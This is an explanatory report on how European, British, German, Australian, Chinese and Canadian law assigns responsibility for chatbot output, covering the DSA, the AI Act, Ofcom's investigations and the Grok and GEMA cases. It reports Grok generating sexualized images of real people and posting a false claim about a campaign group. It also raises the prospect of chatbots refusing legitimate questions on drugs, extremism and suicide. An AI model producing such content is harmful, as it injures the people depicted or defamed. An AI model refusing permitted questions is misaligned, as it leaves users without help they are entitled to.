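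A hosting service that removes a user's file or closes an account must also tell the user the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. OpenAI's general policy is only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons, so European law is stricter than the policy for hosted material. It is less clear whether this duty applies when a filter blocks a single prompt, because the user still has the text and the account.

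Online platforms must give users at least six months to appeal, free of charge, and may not leave the decision on an appeal to software alone. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding. Small businesses are mostly exempt from these platform duties but not from the duties of a hosting service. So if the forum volunteer's app stores her export, the app's developer would have to handle a notice from a parent who says one of the posts is illegal.

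The DSA also covers the kind of decision OpenAI faced before the Tumbler Ridge attack. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime has to be likely, but unlike OpenAI's own test, the DSA doesn't require it to be imminent. If saved chats count as hosted information, a reviewer in Europe who expected an attack in eight months would have to report it without waiting for it to become imminent. The DSA doesn't require companies to search all their users' chats for such threats, so the duty applies only once they know of one.

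### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function alone.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It will have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to minors, users' mental well-being, elections and public security, among other things. It will also have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the DSA up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

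The designation doesn't clearly cover ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people don't experience ChatGPT mainly as a search engine and the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web. The Commission calls such a product a "hybrid service". It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, so it may well leave part of ChatGPT outside the stricter rules.

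OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems" as well as from search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of those systems. Their argument is plausible because ChatGPT can start a search on its own in the middle of a conversation. If a user discusses suicide for an hour and then asks a question that triggers a search, it would make little sense to assess the answer without the conversation before it.

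Even a broad reading would not give every ChatGPT user a right to appeal. The duties to give reasons and hear appeals come from the rules for hosting services and platforms, and they don't apply to a search engine just because it is very large. A user whose account OpenAI closes would still have to show that the relevant part of ChatGPT is a hosting service or platform.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

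The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

"Provider" therefore covers more companies than "model provider". If a shop builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model and offers it under its own name, the shop is normally the provider of the chatbot, while OpenAI is the provider of the model. If the shop only pays for ChatGPT so its staff can write emails, it is a deployer.

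The small business that built the forum app would be a provider too. The volunteer would probably be neither a provider nor a deployer, since moderating a parents' forum in her spare time looks like a personal, non-professional activity. A company that ran the forum and employed moderators would be a deployer.

| Date | Rules that began to apply | Who must follow them |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first bans on harmful uses, such as manipulative systems that cause significant harm | Providers and deployers |
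| August 2025 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data for general-purpose models | Model providers |
| August 2026 | Telling people that they are talking to an AI system, and marking generated content in a machine-readable way | Providers of chatbots and generators |
| August 2026 | Disclosing deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest | Deployers |
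| December 2026 | A ban on AI "nudification", and marking by generators that were already on the market in August | Mainly providers |

The EU has postponed most rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but an app developer could make it so by using it to build a recruitment tool.

The marking rule has an exception similar to OpenAI's transformation exception. A provider doesn't have to mark output if the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the deployer supplied. This should cover correcting the spelling of a letter but not writing the letter. Reducing a 200-post export to one page falls somewhere between the two.

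Vergnolle notes that the nudification ban came into force in the first week of December. It covers systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems whose providers have not taken reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second part matters more for a general chatbot like Grok, because undressing people is not its purpose. The highest fine for breaking one of the Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

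A new EU directive on product liability lets people injured by defective software, including AI, claim compensation if the product was put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, which avoids the American dispute over whether an app is one. It doesn't settle whether a harmful conversation is a defect. Its preamble distinguishes software from information, such as the content of an e-book, and a company could argue that its chatbot's advice is information. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, but not damage to someone's reputation.

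### Britain's gap for private chats

Britain's Online Safety Act looks at what a chatbot lets people do. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains the test, which the regulator has applied since the Act's duties took effect. A chatbot is within the Act in any of these cases:

- Users can share its text, images or videos with other users of the service, for example in a group chat.
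- Users can create bots and make them available to others.
- It searches more than one website or database.
- It can generate pornographic images, video or audio, in which case the company must check users' ages.

Ofcom treats everything that a shared, user-made bot writes as "user-generated content". In Britain that label brings the company under a regulator, while in the United States it might let the company avoid liability for the bot's words. Ofcom wrote its letter after users of one chatbot service had made bots that imitated two dead British girls, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

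A chatbot that has none of these features is outside the Act, however many people use it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) gives the example of a service where people talk only to the chatbot, which doesn't search and can't produce pornography. Ofcom could do nothing about this chatbot's replies, even if it were discussing suicide with a teenager.

Small design changes can determine whether the Act covers an app. The forum volunteer's summarizing app is outside the Act if only she can see the summary and the model works only from her file. The Act may cover it if the small business adds a button to share summaries with other moderators who use the app, or lets the model look things up online. The forum is covered either way because its members post for one another. If she posts the summary there, the same Ofcom rules apply to it as to any other post.

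The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026, lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit serious offenses. The power, described in Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, comes from a new section, 216A, and covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content.

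Ministers have not yet used it. On December 8 the government opened a consultation that runs until January 26, 2027, and it plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking how to close the gap, not whether to close it, and that it proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) adds that the consultation covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act for a user.

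According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, companies in the new category would have to work out how likely their service is to generate illegal material and reduce that risk. That would help with a chatbot that encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. It would do less about a character that encourages a lonely 14-year-old to give up his friends, which may harm him without being illegal.

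According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the new Act also creates criminal offenses aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and these apply to companies as well as individuals. The House of Lords had voted in March for a broader measure that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Users can be guilty too. Since February 6, 2026, it has been illegal in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one.

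### The cases over Grok

Ofcom contacted X on January 5, 2026, about the sexualized images that Grok was posting, and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and removed it quickly.

Ofcom has since narrowed the case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts that had not completed an age check could still open pornography on X in certain circumstances. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and on October 14 Ofcom set aside its inquiry into the duties to protect children. Ofcom made no finding that X had met those duties and may return to them. It was still gathering evidence on illegal content and had not issued a provisional decision.

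If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it.

The investigation covers X but not xAI's standalone Grok app. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't let the regulator investigate illegal images made by the app. In February, Ofcom was still considering a different case against xAI, over whether Grok checked users' ages before showing them pornography. A man who made an illegal picture of a colleague in the Grok app would therefore have committed a crime, but xAI would not have broken any duty under the Act concerning that picture. The picture would come within the Act once he posted it on X.

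Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can examine conduct that Ofcom can't, because a photo of an identifiable woman is her personal data whether or not anyone shares the altered version. On February 3 it began investigating whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the DSA obliges a platform like X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. That duty suits the facts well, because xAI had never assessed @Grok's privacy risks separately. But Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treated enforcement as something regulators had yet to achieve, and asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has.

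The process is slow partly because it has to be fair. Ofcom must let X respond to any provisional decision before making a final one, and a rushed fine could fail in court. But a decision more than a year later can do little for the women in the pictures, though it can deter other companies. Most of the decline in sexualized images came within weeks, while regulators were still asking their first questions. Public outrage put pressure on xAI, and the regulators' inquiries may have added to it, but their effects can't be separated.

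### Two German rulings on who answers for output

German courts have been quicker to decide whether the company or the user is responsible for a chatbot's words. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a society that represents songwriters sued because ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, and that the user who writes a prompt produces the output. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It found that song lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, which made the model a copy under copyright law. It also held OpenAI responsible for the replies, because the company had chosen the training data and run the model, while the users had asked only simple questions that did not dictate the lyrics.

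Under this reasoning, a court could reach a different result when the user contributes more to the output. Someone who pastes in a whole song and asks for a corrected copy has supplied the protected text, and someone who spends an hour getting around a refusal is more plausibly the author of what the chatbot then produces. The court also dismissed GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it.

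Grok falsely claimed in a post on X that Campact, a German campaign group, received much of its funding from taxpayers. Campact asked for an injunction, and in September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop making the claim or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it had appeared on Grok's account.

The court issued this interim order without a full trial, and xAI could challenge it. The court's reasoning applies most strongly to public replies, where a company runs an account under its product's name and readers see the account making a claim. It is harder to apply to private chats. In the American *Walters* case, only one journalist saw ChatGPT's false accusation, whereas anyone on X could read what Grok had written about Campact.

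Both German courts held the company that ran the model responsible, at least for now. Neither case involved an app developer between that company and the user. If a travel company's chatbot, built on OpenAI's model, had recited the songs, GEMA could have argued that the travel company published them and that OpenAI's model contained them. The contract between the two companies might determine which of them finally paid, but it would not stop GEMA from suing both.

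### Australia, China and Canada

Other countries have assigned duties more directly, with very different penalties.

| Country | Who must act | Since when | What they must do | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Companies that offer AI companions | March 2026 | Check ages and keep minors away from sexual content and content that encourages self-harm | Civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million |
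| China, generative AI | Companies that offer generative AI to the public, including through a programming interface | August 2023 | Answer for content as its producer, stop illegal output, and act against users who break the law | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension of the service |
| China, human-like AI | Companies whose AI imitates a person and offers emotional interaction | July 2026 | Respond to signs of suicide or dependence, and give minors extra protection | Official penalties, including restrictions on the service |
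| Canada, after Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI, under promises it made to the government | February 2026 | Refer more dangerous users to the police and improve detection of banned users who return | No penalty attached to the promises themselves |

Companies in Australia help draft industry codes, which the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, can enforce once it has registered them. The codes restrict some content for minors even when it is legal for adults, so they address a harm that Britain's planned rules may miss. Companies therefore have to check users' ages to keep minors out of, for example, sexual conversations, and this usually means collecting more information about everyone.

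China assigns responsibility most clearly. Its 2023 rules hold the company that offers the service responsible as the producer of the content, so it can't argue that the user was the real author. Users also bear some responsibility, since the company must warn, restrict or cut off people who use the service illegally and keep records of what they did. The banned content includes material that undermines the state's power or its socialist system, so the rules can require a company to report dissidents as well as stop fraud.

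Canada relied on pressure after the attack. Ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and the company soon promised the changes to its referral policy. A letter can change a company's behavior faster than a bill, but it covers only the company that signed it, not other chatbot services that receive the same messages. Canada's privacy commissioner also has limited power in the Grok case. Under federal privacy law, the commissioner can recommend changes and take a company to court but can't impose a fine, so X and xAI could refuse to suspend Grok's image tool without paying a fine.

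### What companies and civil-liberties groups object to

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, argues that bringing chatbots into the Online Safety Act would require tailored rules and complicate a law that is already too prescriptive. His point about tailored rules is reasonable, because much of the Act concerns posts that people can report and companies can remove, while any harm from a chatbot's private reply has usually happened by the time someone reports it. But the present law is complicated too, since app developers have to work out whether adding a search function will make their product subject to regulation.

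The powers given to ministers raise a constitutional objection. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the amendment let ministers change any provision of the Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and quotes a critic who objected to such wide powers. Ministers answer, correctly, that technology moves faster than legislation, but that is also a reason for caution, because a later government could use the same section to require far more scanning of private chats than anyone is proposing now. The regulations will at least go before Parliament, and their text will show how much power ministers have claimed.

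*The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) summarizes a wider dispute about the Act. Some critics think it threatens free expression, privacy and data security, while others think it protects children too weakly and does too little about AI. Elon Musk, one of the first group, accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship when it threatened to act over Grok. That objection is weak when applied to sexual images of children or of women who never agreed to them, because very few people defend such images as speech. It is stronger if ministers ask companies to make their chatbots avoid anything that might be illegal, because cautious companies will then refuse questions about drugs, extremism and suicide that people have good reasons to ask.

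Privacy is the harder problem. A company can reduce illegal output by training its model better, without reading anyone's chats. But if a regulator asks for proof that this works in long conversations, the company will want to examine real ones, where people disclose the most. British officials describe chatbots as a danger partly because they talk to one person in private, often for hours, which is also why many users value them.
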